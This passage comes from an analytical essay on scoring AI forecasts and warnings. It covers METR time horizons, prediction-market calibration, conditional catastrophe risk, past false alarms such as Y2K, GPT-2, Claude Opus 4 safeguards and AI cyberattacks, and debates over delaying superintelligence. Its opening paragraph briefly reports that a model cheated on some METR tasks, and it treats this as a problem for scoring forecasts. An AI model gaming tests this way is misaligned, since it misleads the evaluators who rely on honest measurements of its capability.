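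Cheating by models also makes forecasts harder to score. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of the tasks when METR tested it. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as success. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. Forecasters who had predicted 11 hours and 270 hours could each have claimed to be right, so a question about such a measure has to specify in advance how to score cheating.

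Other critics doubt that the horizon measures anything that matters outside the test. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared it with figures that OpenAI and Google published on how well their models do work assigned by employees. Naam calculated that the models manage tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with 80% reliability. Horizons for the same models, estimated from their scores on other tests, are 33 and 41 times as long. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI soon surpasses people, overshoots both companies' figures by a factor of more than 100.

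The comparison is less direct than these ratios make it look. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, while a company's own tasks depend on background knowledge that an employee has and the model may lack. Some of those company tasks may also have been impossible as assigned, an objection that Naam discusses. METR says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's eight-hour day. Some of its newer tests require judgment. In one, models had to design an evaluation that METR could use in its research, and Faisal reports that none of the designs was good enough.

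Forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on tasks with checkable answers, while some of the boldest predictions overestimated how well it would do in ordinary work. This difference matters for judging danger. Finding a flaw in a computer system has a checkable result, so fast progress on such tasks could make cyberattacks worse even if AI stays poor at office work. Taking control of a country would depend far more on judgment, negotiation and handling unclear instructions.

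### How far good calibration extends

A group can be wrong about AI and still be well calibrated on the whole. The largest test of overall calibration uses prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents is roughly a 30% forecast. *The knowability of the future* analyses about one million resolved contracts from four markets, covering twelve subjects and periods from hours to years. Events priced at a given probability happened about that often, even early on, when traders had little information.

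The result is good evidence that probabilities produced by many people can be well calibrated, which makes it hard to dismiss every numerical forecast as a guess. But good calibration across all subjects doesn't guarantee good calibration in any one of them. Suppose a group gives a 30% chance to each of 100 advances in AI and 100 in climate technology. If 50 of the AI advances and 10 of the climate ones happen, the group will look perfectly calibrated overall, since 60 of the 200, or 30%, came true. Its forecasts will still have been far too low for AI and far too high for climate technology, much as in the tournament.

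Calibration also doesn't measure discrimination. On the prediction market Kalshi, about 40% of resolved sports, politics and cryptocurrency contracts paid out. Someone who forecast 40% for each would have been well calibrated without knowing anything about the teams, candidates or coins.

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, examined 292 million trades on two markets and found that pricing errors depend on the subject and on how far ahead the event is. Prices for distant events tend to be too close to 50%. Le estimated the multiplier that the log-odds of a price need to match how often the events happened, where 1 means perfect calibration. The average was 0.99 in the last hour before a contract closed and 1.32 more than a month before, so a contract priced at 70 cents that far ahead had about a 75% chance of paying out. For politics, the multiplier was 1.73.

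The average multiplier converts the price of a 5-cent contract more than a month ahead to log-odds of 1.32 × −2.94, or −3.89, a probability of about 2%. If people made the same error about AI, their small estimates for distant dates would be too high. But traders have a reason to leave such prices too high, because betting against a 5-cent contract ties up 95 cents for months to win 5. Experts answering a survey don't have that reason. Le's main analysis also leaves out prices below 5 cents, where most estimates of AI catastrophe would fall, and groups together everything more than a month away.

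Individuals often make the opposite mistake. Rethink Priorities studied forecasts from two public websites and found that newer and less dedicated forecasters were commonly overconfident: their probabilities were too close to 0% or 100%. An overconfident forecaster who says 1% should have given a higher number. So the record of ordinary forecasts gives a reason to lower small estimates if they err the way market prices do, and to raise them if they err the way novices do. Rethink Priorities also notes that there are few public records of scored forecasts more than about a year ahead, so nobody can look up which error dominates over twenty-five years.

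### From underestimated capability to underestimated risk

If forecasters expected AI to improve too slowly, they may also have put the risk of catastrophe too low. How much too low depends on how they arrived at it. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a probability of w and considers only two possibilities, slow and rapid. Then

total risk = (1 − w) × (risk if progress is slow) + w × (risk if progress is rapid)

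The panel's median probabilities of a catastrophe by 2050 were 1% under slow progress and 5% under rapid progress. If a forecaster sets w, the probability of rapid progress, at 25%, the overall probability of catastrophe is 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5%, or 2%. If a run of surprises leads the forecaster to raise w to 75%, the overall probability becomes 4%.

That large change of mind about AI only doubles the risk. Even someone certain of rapid progress would put the risk at only 5%. In the tournament, the AI experts' median for a catastrophe by 2050 was about seven times the superforecasters'. If the risks are like the panel's, an error about the speed of progress couldn't explain a gap that wide, so the rest must come from different views of what happens once AI is highly capable. A forecaster who says 10% must also think rapid progress is at least twice as dangerous as the median expert thinks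 it is.

The calculation is a guide to the size of the effect and not a reconstruction of what the panel believes. Medians don't have to combine in this way. Imagine a panel of three experts:

| | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 10% | 1% | 30% | 3.9% |
| Expert B | 25% | 2% | 5% | 2.75% |
| Expert C | 80% | 0.5% | 4% | 3.3% |
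| Median | 25% | 1% | 5% | 3.3% |

Applying the formula to the three medians gives 2%, but all three experts estimated a higher risk. The survey also included a scenario of moderate progress. If the risk in that scenario were 2%, moving 50 percentage points of probability from moderate to rapid progress would add 1.5 points to the total risk, compared with 2 points for moving them from slow to rapid.

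#### Whether the conditional risk should change too

The formula assumes that a forecaster who was wrong about w was still right about the risk under rapid progress. But there are reasons to think that errors in the two estimates are correlated. Someone who assumes that the world usually changes slowly may underestimate both how soon AI becomes powerful and how much damage it does. An expert who estimated the risk from highly capable AI while picturing it in 2045, after twenty years of safety research and new laws, should also raise that estimate if it comes in 2030.

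An ability that arrives early may be less dangerous than forecasters imagined. Someone who in 2022 expected AI to win olympiad gold in the 2030s probably also pictured AI doing other things by then, such as running a business or planning for months without help. When the gold medal came in 2025, AI still couldn't do much of the rest. The medal came earlier than expected partly because AI was improving quickly and partly because the olympiad was easier for AI than it had seemed. Forecasters should therefore raise their probability of rapid progress but lower their estimate of how dangerous that milestone is.

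The panel's eighth wave of questions, in April and May 2026, shows that people can come to expect much more from AI without becoming pessimists. It repeated a question from summer 2025 about how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, like agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the two groups narrowed by about half in nine months.

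On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do. If a majority of the panel comes to agree this century that artificial general intelligence exists, the median superforecaster expected that to happen by 2047 and the median expert by 2050. In the 2022 tournament, which used a different definition of advanced AI, superforecasters expected it 14 years later than experts did. Yet 69.8% of superforecasters in the eighth wave expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42.0% of the public. The public also expected AI to matter least. Someone can expect AI to be good on balance and still see a 2% chance of catastrophe, but these answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that superforecasters dismissed the danger only because they thought AI would stay weak.

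The institute could test this by asking the same people every year for the probability of slow, moderate and rapid progress, and for the risk under each. If their overall risk estimate rose only because they expected faster progress, the three conditional risks would stay the same. If the conditional risks rose too, it would show that the surprises had also changed their view of the danger.

#### A biological capability that had already arrived

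In a rare case, biosecurity experts estimated a risk conditional on an AI capability, and a model was then found to have that capability. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the experts for the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. Most of the experts expected that to happen after 2030. When the institute and the testing organisation SecureBio checked, they found that OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, had already done it.

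Taken at face value, the experts' answers meant that the risk was already five times as high as they had thought. They were wrong about whether the ability existed, not about how dangerous it would be. Anyone who used the 0.3% to decide on precautions would have relied on a number that the experts would have rejected had they known the test result.

The objection about early milestones applies here too. The experts may have pictured a model that could guide a beginner through an entire dangerous project. The test covered only one part of that, answering difficult questions about laboratory problems, and a later trial found no significant benefit from AI help for novices doing real laboratory tasks. If the test was a poor proxy for the wider ability, the right estimate is between 0.3% and 1.5%.

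The same experts thought that precautions could offset most of the increase. When they assumed that governments would require companies to screen synthetic DNA orders and that AI developers would put strong safeguards on their models, their median estimate fell from 1.5% to 0.4%, even with the more capable AI.

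## Counting false alarms and missed warnings

People who hear a warning of harm may prevent the harm, whereas a forecast of a test score rarely changes the score. Measuring how often past warnings were right therefore requires a record of what people did about them as well as what happened.

### What a scorer needs to know

Scoring a warning requires knowing what harm the warner predicted, how likely they thought it was, when they expected it to happen by, and what people did in response. US tornado warnings nearly meet this standard because each one names an area and a short period. The National Weather Service can calculate the share of tornadoes it warned about and the share of its warnings that no tornado followed (the *false alarm ratio*). According to Trainor and colleagues (2015), 74% of the agency's tornado warnings over five years were false alarms.

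Most warnings about AI have no stated probability, and many have no deadline. If someone says only that AI "could" cause a disaster, no outcome can prove them wrong.

How much a false alarm counts against the person who gave the warning also depends on the probability they stated. Someone who warns of twenty unrelated dangers and gives each a 10% chance should expect about eighteen of them not to happen. If those estimates are right, there is a 12% chance that none will happen, so even twenty false alarms would be only weak evidence of exaggeration. If the person had given each danger a 50% chance, the chance of twenty false alarms would be about one in a million.

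If people act on a correct warning, the result is a hit. If they ignore it and the harm follows, they are responsible for a miss.

### Why a quiet period says little

Suppose a worried forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe over ten years at 10%, and a sceptic puts it at 0.1%. If the risk is the same every year, the worried forecaster's estimate implies a 96.9% chance of getting through the first three years without a catastrophe, and the sceptic's implies a 99.97% chance. Three years without a catastrophe would therefore favour the sceptic by a ratio of only about 1.03 to 1. It would take about 220 such years to favour the sceptic by 10 to 1.

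The ratio is even smaller if the worried forecaster expects most of the danger late in the decade, when AI is more capable. If only 2 of the 10 percentage points fall in the first three years, the ratio is 1.02 to 1. A catastrophe in those years, however, would favour the worried forecaster by about 100 to 1, assuming the danger is constant.

Years without a catastrophe are stronger evidence against bolder forecasts. If someone had predicted a catastrophe within three years with 90% confidence, three years without one would favour the sceptic by about 10 to 1. Such years are also stronger evidence if the forecasters disagree about what would happen before a catastrophe. Suppose the worried forecaster gives an 80% chance that a smaller AI accident kills dozens of people within three years, and the sceptic gives 20%. If no such accident happens, the evidence favours the sceptic by 4 to 1.

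### When a warning leads to prevention

In the 1990s, programmers warned that many computers stored years as two digits and would mistake 2000 for 1900. Organisations spent years finding and repairing the faults. Scientific American put the cost at more than $100 billion in the United States and more than $250 billion worldwide. Only minor problems occurred when the new year came, and many people concluded that the danger had been invented.

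The quiet new year is poor evidence for that conclusion. Suppose that, if the warning was right, the chance of serious failures was 90% without repairs and 5% with them. After the repairs, the chance of a quiet new year was then 95% if the warning was right and nearly 100% if it was wrong, so the quiet hardly favours either view. Without repairs, a quiet new year would have favoured the view that the warning was wrong by about 10 to 1.

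People who worked on the repairs were sure the repairs had mattered. John Koskinen, who chaired President Clinton's council on the problem, testified that he knew of nobody working on it who doubted they had avoided "a major risk of systemic failure", according to a Newsday article twenty years later. In *Separating Hype from Reality*, David Eddy, a programmer often credited with coining the name "Y2K", complained to Winter that people took the lack of disasters as proof of a hoax. These people knew the systems well, but they also had a motive to believe that their work had been necessary.

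A better test is to look at those who did little to prepare. South Korea, Russia and many small businesses were among them, and they came through without serious trouble. The economist John Quiggin had predicted few critical problems anywhere. In *Y2K*, he describes small businesses and schools that found the repairs too hard and waited to fix things when they failed. But The Conversation points out that software makers had sent out corrections worldwide, which partly protected those who had done nothing. It also cites code reviews and preparedness exercises as evidence that the damage would have been much worse without the preparation.

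Organisations could have measured the danger more directly by setting the clock forward on an unrepaired copy of a system. This test would have shown whether the system failed, but not how much harm the failure would have done or whether a cheaper repair would have been enough. Quiggin notes that there was almost no serious peer-reviewed research on how bad the problem was or on the costs and benefits of different responses.

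The warning was therefore a hit for the systems in which programmers found and fixed serious faults. The larger claim that society faced widespread breakdown remains undecided, as does whether the repairs were worth $250 billion.

Forecasters who warn of a risk can reduce this problem by giving two probabilities, one if people act and one if they don't. The biosecurity experts did this when they estimated the risk of an epidemic with and without precautions. If people then act, a scorer can at least check the lower number.

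### AI warnings and their outcomes

#### GPT-2

In early 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly coherent text. OpenAI worried that people would misuse the model, so it first released a small version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and held back the larger ones. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the delays gave OpenAI time to analyse risks and benefits. After six months, OpenAI had released a version with 774 million parameters and planned to release the largest, with 1.5 billion, a few months later unless it learned of misuse or a partner found a problem.

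OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2 that November and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using the model for spam and phishing, but had found no documented cases. It acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat and that others could build similar models. Delaying the release would have done little if a determined group could copy the model.

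The warning about GPT-2 was probably a false alarm. The evidence isn't conclusive, because OpenAI withheld the largest model for most of the time it was looking for misuse. But people had been able to use a version half that size for months, and if the largest model were seriously dangerous, the smaller one would probably have shown some sign of it.

The alarm also did fairly little harm. The main harm was that outsiders waited months for a model. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the AI community would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating them. Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for AI, praised the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

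OpenAI also predicted that misuse would become more likely as AI-written text became more reliable. That prediction had no deadline, so later misuse of far more capable models shouldn't count as a hit for the 2019 alarm.

#### Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models. The company's policy requires these safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of ability to help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or if the company can't show that the model is far enough below that level. Anthropic hadn't determined that Opus 4 had reached that level, but later explained that it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education make such weapons.

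Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*) that in such a case "we want to bias towards caution", and that the company didn't claim to know the model was risky. He was describing a response bias without a belief bias, since Anthropic acted as if the danger were real without concluding that it was.

The safeguards included more than 100 security measures against theft of the model, as well as classifiers, programs that monitor conversations and block dangerous answers. The classifiers required moderate extra computing and sometimes blocked harmless questions. Anthropic said it might remove the safeguards if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

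#### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could give beginners this kind of help. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Half could use the internet with AI blocked, and the other half could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Opus 4. They worked without human guidance in 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

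The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks that stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The participants with AI did somewhat better on other measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore consistent with a modest benefit, or even a sizeable one.

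The researchers had turned off the safety classifiers, so the result doesn't have the problem that makes the Y2K warnings hard to score. If safeguards had stopped the models from helping, the trial would have shown little about the danger without safeguards.

Experts and superforecasters overestimated both how many participants would complete the core tasks and how much AI would help them. They had expected 12% to succeed without AI and 27% with it. Forecasts of AI test scores, by contrast, were too low. Someone who raises an estimate of danger because AI keeps beating expectations on tests should therefore be careful, since the help it gives people in a laboratory may fall short of expectations.

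#### Was the precaution a mistake?

The trial started after Anthropic had made its decision, so it can't show that the decision was unreasonable at the time. It can give only a rough idea of whether the danger was smaller than it looked, because so few people finished the tasks. The researchers calculated that the trial had a 73% chance of detecting an effect if AI had tripled the odds of success, and only a 36% chance if AI had doubled them.

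Suppose someone at Anthropic had thought there was a 20% chance that the model would triple a novice's odds and an 80% chance that it would make no difference. The trial would have a 27% chance of finding no significant effect if the model tripled the odds, and about a 95% chance if it made no difference. By Bayes' rule, the lack of a significant result should lower the 20% to about 7%. If the feared effect was a doubling, the 20% should fall only to about 14%. The slightly lower success rate in the AI group is a reason to lower both estimates somewhat further.

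A 7% chance of a tripling would still justify the safeguards if the threshold for keeping them were 1%, but if it were 10%, Anthropic would now have a reason to relax them for that model.

Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Some people may get more out of AI than these participants did, and later models may be more helpful. Anthropic's alarm is best classified as undecided, leaning toward false alarm for novices using mid-2025 models.

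#### AI-assisted cyberattacks

In June 2026, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI could transform cyberattack and defence within months rather than years. Software makers then released patches at record rates. But *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that by 22 September nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks.

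Anyone who scored the warning that day would have leaned toward calling it a false alarm. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using software designed to test defences, together with either cheap AI models that anyone can download or illegally resold access to other models. Martin (2026) adds in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers were exploiting only familiar weaknesses, and that AI had mainly reduced the margin for error of organisations that neglected basic security.

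The warning was a hit in predicting more attacks within months, but it was also a miss for the organisations that neglected basic security and were attacked. Whether AI has "transformed" cyber operations is undecided, because it was never clear what would count as a transformation. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, one of the agencies in the alliance that gave the warning, so an independent count of incidents would be stronger evidence. But the record number of corrections may have prevented some attacks, in which case the rise understates the original danger.

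In November 2026, the NCSC warned in *Cyber chief* that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The warning has a deadline but no stated probability. Before November 2028, someone should decide whether an attempted break-in at a power company would count as such an attack, or only one that cuts off the electricity.

| Warning | Response | Classification |
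|---|---|---|
| Failures in the year 2000 | Worldwide repairs | Hit for systems with serious faults, undecided for widespread breakdown |
| Misuse of GPT-2, 2019 | Delayed release of larger versions | Probable false alarm |
| Help with weapons from Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Stronger safeguards | Undecided, leaning toward false alarm for novices |
| AI-assisted cyberattacks, June 2026 | Record number of software corrections, but uneven basic security | Hit for more attacks, miss for organisations that neglected the basics, undecided for a transformation |
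| AI attacks on British infrastructure, November 2026 | Too early to assess | Undecided until November 2028 |

This list starts from warnings, so it leaves out dangers that nobody warned about. To find those, researchers have to start from the harm and check whether there was a warning. Black and Ashley did this for 1,136 tornado deaths in the United States between 1986 and 2007 in *The Relationship between Tornadic and Nontornadic Convective Wind Fatalities and Warnings*, and found that 23.7% happened with no warning in effect. So a large majority of a system's warnings can be false alarms, and the system can still miss many real dangers.

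### A review of 88 alleged false alarms

The European Environment Agency tried to count false alarms in environmental and health regulation. An earlier volume of its reports described only dangers that governments had ignored for too long. Its editors had asked industry representatives for cases of needless precaution but received no suitable examples. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, therefore searched for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of them from a handful of publications.

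They then compared each case with the conclusions of international scientific panels, or with national reviews and journal articles if there were no panels. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected danger wasn't real.

| Result | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The danger was real | 28 | Acid rain |
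| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators hadn't acted | 11 | Measles-mumps-rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The review's definition of a false alarm explains much of why it found only four in a collection of alleged ones. Many British parents stopped vaccinating their children with MMR over a feared link to autism, which large studies did not find. This was a false alarm in the ordinary sense, but the review excludes it because no regulator restricted the vaccine. Cambridge Network published a similar criticism, which also objected that "high confidence" was Hansen and Tickner's own judgement. They accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

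The false alarm rate also depends on the denominator. Four false alarms out of 88 cases is under 5%, but only 32 cases ended in a clear verdict of real danger or false alarm, and four out of 32 is 12.5%. If all the unsettled cases turned out to be false alarms, the total would be 36 out of 88, or 41%.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with misses. Their method can't establish this, because they collected alleged false alarms but didn't search for misses in the same way. Many of the alleged false alarms were real dangers, though, which is a good reason to check the details when someone cites a famous false alarm.

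#### The swine flu programme

Acting on one of the four false alarms may still have been sensible. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new flu strain that resembled the 1918 pandemic strain, and one of them died. As far as scientists knew, no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population.

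About 40 million people received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. The government suspended the programme after 107 cases of a rare nerve disease were reported, six of them fatal. The disease was more common among vaccinated people. Lawsuits and state spending raised the total cost to around $225 million.

The flu pandemics of 1957 and 1968 killed tens of thousands of people in the country and cost it $7 billion and $3.9 billion. Counting only money, a $225 million programme that prevented such a loss would be worthwhile if the chance of a pandemic was above roughly 3 to 6%. If it prevented only half the loss, the threshold would be 6 to 12%. Many scientists would presumably have put the chance higher than that, given what they then believed about new strains.

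It may have been better, though, to make the vaccine and store it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic, as one member of the government's vaccine committee suggested. That would have spared people the side effects when no pandemic came. Other experts thought distribution would then take too long. They had some reason to, because in 1957 people had received only about a quarter of the doses before massive outbreaks began.

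### What false alarms cost in lives

Tornado warnings are frequent enough that researchers can measure how false alarms affect people's safety. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, allowing for other differences between them. Where the false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12 to 29% more people and injured 14 to 32% more.

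Simmons and Sutter also found that false alarms and the length of advance warning had effects of about the same size on casualties. They concluded that the Weather Service couldn't reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by doing the reverse.

The obvious explanation is that people stop taking shelter after too many false alarms, but the study didn't observe that directly. As Black and Ashley point out, it used deaths and injuries as a stand-in for how people respond.

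Surveys of how people respond to warnings have had conflicting results. Trainor and colleagues found that people's reactions depended on their county's actual false alarm ratio, even though they had little idea what that ratio was. *Cry Wolf Effect?*, a study of 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States, found that actual false alarm ratios didn't predict whether people protected themselves. The extra deaths are a good reason to count lost trust as a cost of false alarms, but the size of that cost is uncertain.

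Lost trust lowers e, the share of the danger that a precaution removes. Suppose an AI safety rule would remove 20% of a danger, but after several false alarms companies follow it less carefully and it removes only 16%. The threshold for adopting the rule then rises by a quarter. The tornado figures can't show how large this effect would be for AI, because a household may hear tornado warnings every year and decide for itself whether to shelter, while governments hear a few major AI warnings from different people and can make companies comply.

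### What past warnings can say about a new technology

The false alarm ratio is about 75% for tornado warnings and 12.5% for the environmental cases with a clear verdict. Forecasters warn even when a tornado is fairly unlikely, because sheltering for half an hour is a small disruption. Regulation is slower and more expensive, and officials often wait for stronger evidence. The lower ratio therefore doesn't mean that regulators judge evidence better than forecasters. A ratio from either field would apply to AI only if people gave AI warnings at a similar probability of danger.

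AI's own record is too short to replace these figures. If we count GPT-2 as a false alarm and the rise in cyberattacks as a hit, the false alarm ratio is one in two. With only two cases, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 99%.

None of the 88 environmental cases was a warning of human extinction, and the AI cases with a verdict concern spam, phishing and cyberattacks. These cases may help someone judge the next warning of a similar harm, but they provide very little evidence about whether AI will kill everyone.

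Past cases are more useful for estimating how long it takes to learn whether a warning was right. In 1977, US regulators required a cancer warning on saccharin, an artificial sweetener, because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Later research suggested that the mechanism doesn't apply to humans. More than a third of the 88 environmental cases were still unsettled when Hansen and Tickner reviewed them, some decades after the first alarm. A government that adopts a precaution against AI should therefore be prepared to keep it in place for years before anyone can tell whether it was needed.

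## Arguments for and against erring toward alarm

Erring toward alarm means accepting more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses. Probably the best-known argument for it is that keeping a precaution in place for years is easier to defend if going without it could cause an irreversible loss.

### Extinction is permanent, but a delay can end

The argument from irreversibility runs as follows:

- If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to correct the mistake.
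- If a government delays an AI system that turns out to be harmless, it can lift the delay.
- People will know more about the danger later than they do now.
- Therefore, a government that is unsure whether a system is safe should delay it.

Suppose a company has built a system with a 10% chance of being dangerous. Releasing it will bring the public $20 billion of benefits if it is safe and do $100 billion of damage if it isn't. An immediate release is worth 0.9 × $20 billion − 0.1 × $100 billion, or $8 billion on average. If the company first runs a year of tests that reveal for certain whether the system is dangerous, and releases it only if it is safe, the average value rises to 0.9 × $20 billion, or $18 billion. The extra $10 billion is the *option value* of waiting, the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. If the year of testing costs $1 billion in total, the average net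 gain from waiting is $9 billion.

The result depends on the company learning something from the tests and on the delay ending. If the company learns nothing, it has lost $1 billion and faces the same choice as before. If the delay has more than a 50% chance of becoming permanent, releasing the system immediately is better on average, despite the 10% chance of danger.

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) make a stronger version of the argument in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. They distinguish recoverable harm from *ruin*, which is total and irreversible, like a gambler losing an entire fortune. Small chances of ruin add up. If a society takes a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin 10,000 times, it has a 63% chance of being ruined, and if it continues forever, ruin is practically certain. They conclude that we should treat any genuine risk of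 total ruin as if it were inevitable, and that no benefit can outweigh it.

The argument that repeated risks make ruin almost certain is correct if the risk stays the same each time. But if the first dangerous technology carries a 1% risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the total never reaches 2%. A society that learns quickly enough can therefore keep taking such risks and probably survive. Rejecting a technology also leaves some risk of ruin. People would still face the risk of pandemics and nuclear war every year, and if AI could make those less likely, a society without it might be ruined as those risks accumulate.

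A lot also depends on which technologies people classify as ruinous. In 2014, Taleb and colleagues would have allowed small amounts of nuclear energy, because an accident would do only local damage, but they called for severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can spread. Almost 90% of US corn was already genetically modified. Twelve years without an ecological collapse are only weak evidence against a small annual risk, so someone who accepted their reasoning then could still accept it today, and a ban based on it might never end.

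### The people who die during a delay

The best objection to the argument from irreversibility is that delay also causes irreversible deaths. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that a superintelligence might cure. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

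His simplest model assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, and life expectancy rises to about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

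Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety research reduces the risk of extinction over time. People have a 2.5% chance of dying in each year of delay, so waiting another year is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk by more than about two percentage points. If the risk starts at 10% and halves every year, the best delay is about 19 months, which brings the risk down to 3.4%. If it instead falls by only a tenth each year, it is better to launch immediately. If the risk starts at 2%, even a one-year delay that eliminated it would shorten life expectancy.

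That last result depends on an unrealistic death rate. Bostrom's rate of 2.5% a year would mean about 205 million deaths annually. About 170,000 people actually die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the population. Bostrom's rate gives the right average lifespan, but it makes too many people die in the first few years. With the real rate, a one-year delay that removed a 2% chance of extinction would be well worth it.

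The model also counts only people alive now. Bostrom leaves future generations for later work and notes that his 2003 paper showed very long delays can be best if they are counted. He says the analysis alone doesn't support any particular policy. In the model, older people should want an earlier launch because they have less time to wait, but in *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, who is 58, calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

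#### What experts expect to gain

Most experts expect AI to bring much smaller gains than a 1,400-year life. In June and July 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel answered its tenth set of questions, which were about AI's benefits. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the experts' median forecasts were:

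| | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| US life expectancy in 2100 (79 years in 2023) | 85 years | 95 years |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 (about 2.5 million in 2023) | 1.65 million | 500,000 |

They also expected rapid progress to raise economic growth in advanced economies to 5% a year in 2050, from about 2% over the past two decades. Growth in developing economies would stay close to 6%. Forecasters expected life satisfaction to barely change however fast AI improved.

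If superintelligence added ten years to the 40 years people have left, the highest acceptable chance of extinction in Bostrom's simple model would fall from 97% to 20%. Even 20% is too high, because the panel expects the ten-year gain in 2100, when most people alive today will be dead.

A rough calculation from the same panel's forecasts suggests that rapid progress would prevent about 11.5 million deaths from the three diseases by 2050, assuming the gap in deaths between rapid and slow progress grows steadily from zero in 2030. But the experts gave a catastrophe by 2050 a 5% chance under rapid progress and a 1% chance under slow progress. A catastrophe would kill at least 800 million people, so the extra four percentage points amount to at least 32 million expected deaths. On these figures, slower progress would save lives on balance, provided the speed of progress causes the extra danger.

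However, these three diseases cause only about 4% of the world's deaths. If rapid progress also prevented 2% of all other deaths over those twenty years, it would save more lives than slower progress. Many of the people it saved would be old, whereas a catastrophe might kill people of every age, so counting years of life instead of lives would favour slower progress again. The deaths caused by delay are a serious concern, but the panel's forecasts don't show that they outnumber the deaths a delay might prevent.

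#### Precautions that are hard to lift

Some delays may also be harder to end than the argument assumes. Bostrom describes how a brief moratorium could become permanent, or how enforcing it could require a powerful system of control that governments later keep. Computer hardware might keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances dangerously fast afterward. A pause that comes too early could also reduce public trust, as other false alarms can, and make people less willing to pause when it matters.

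A supporter of caution can respond by choosing precautions that end easily. Bostrom himself suggests developing highly capable AI quickly and then, if necessary, pausing for months or a few years before deploying it fully. Safety researchers would learn most at that stage because they could study the actual system. A company that is ahead could also use its lead for extra testing, and the pause would end by itself once a competitor caught up. Bostrom notes, though, that companies' leads are now only a few months.

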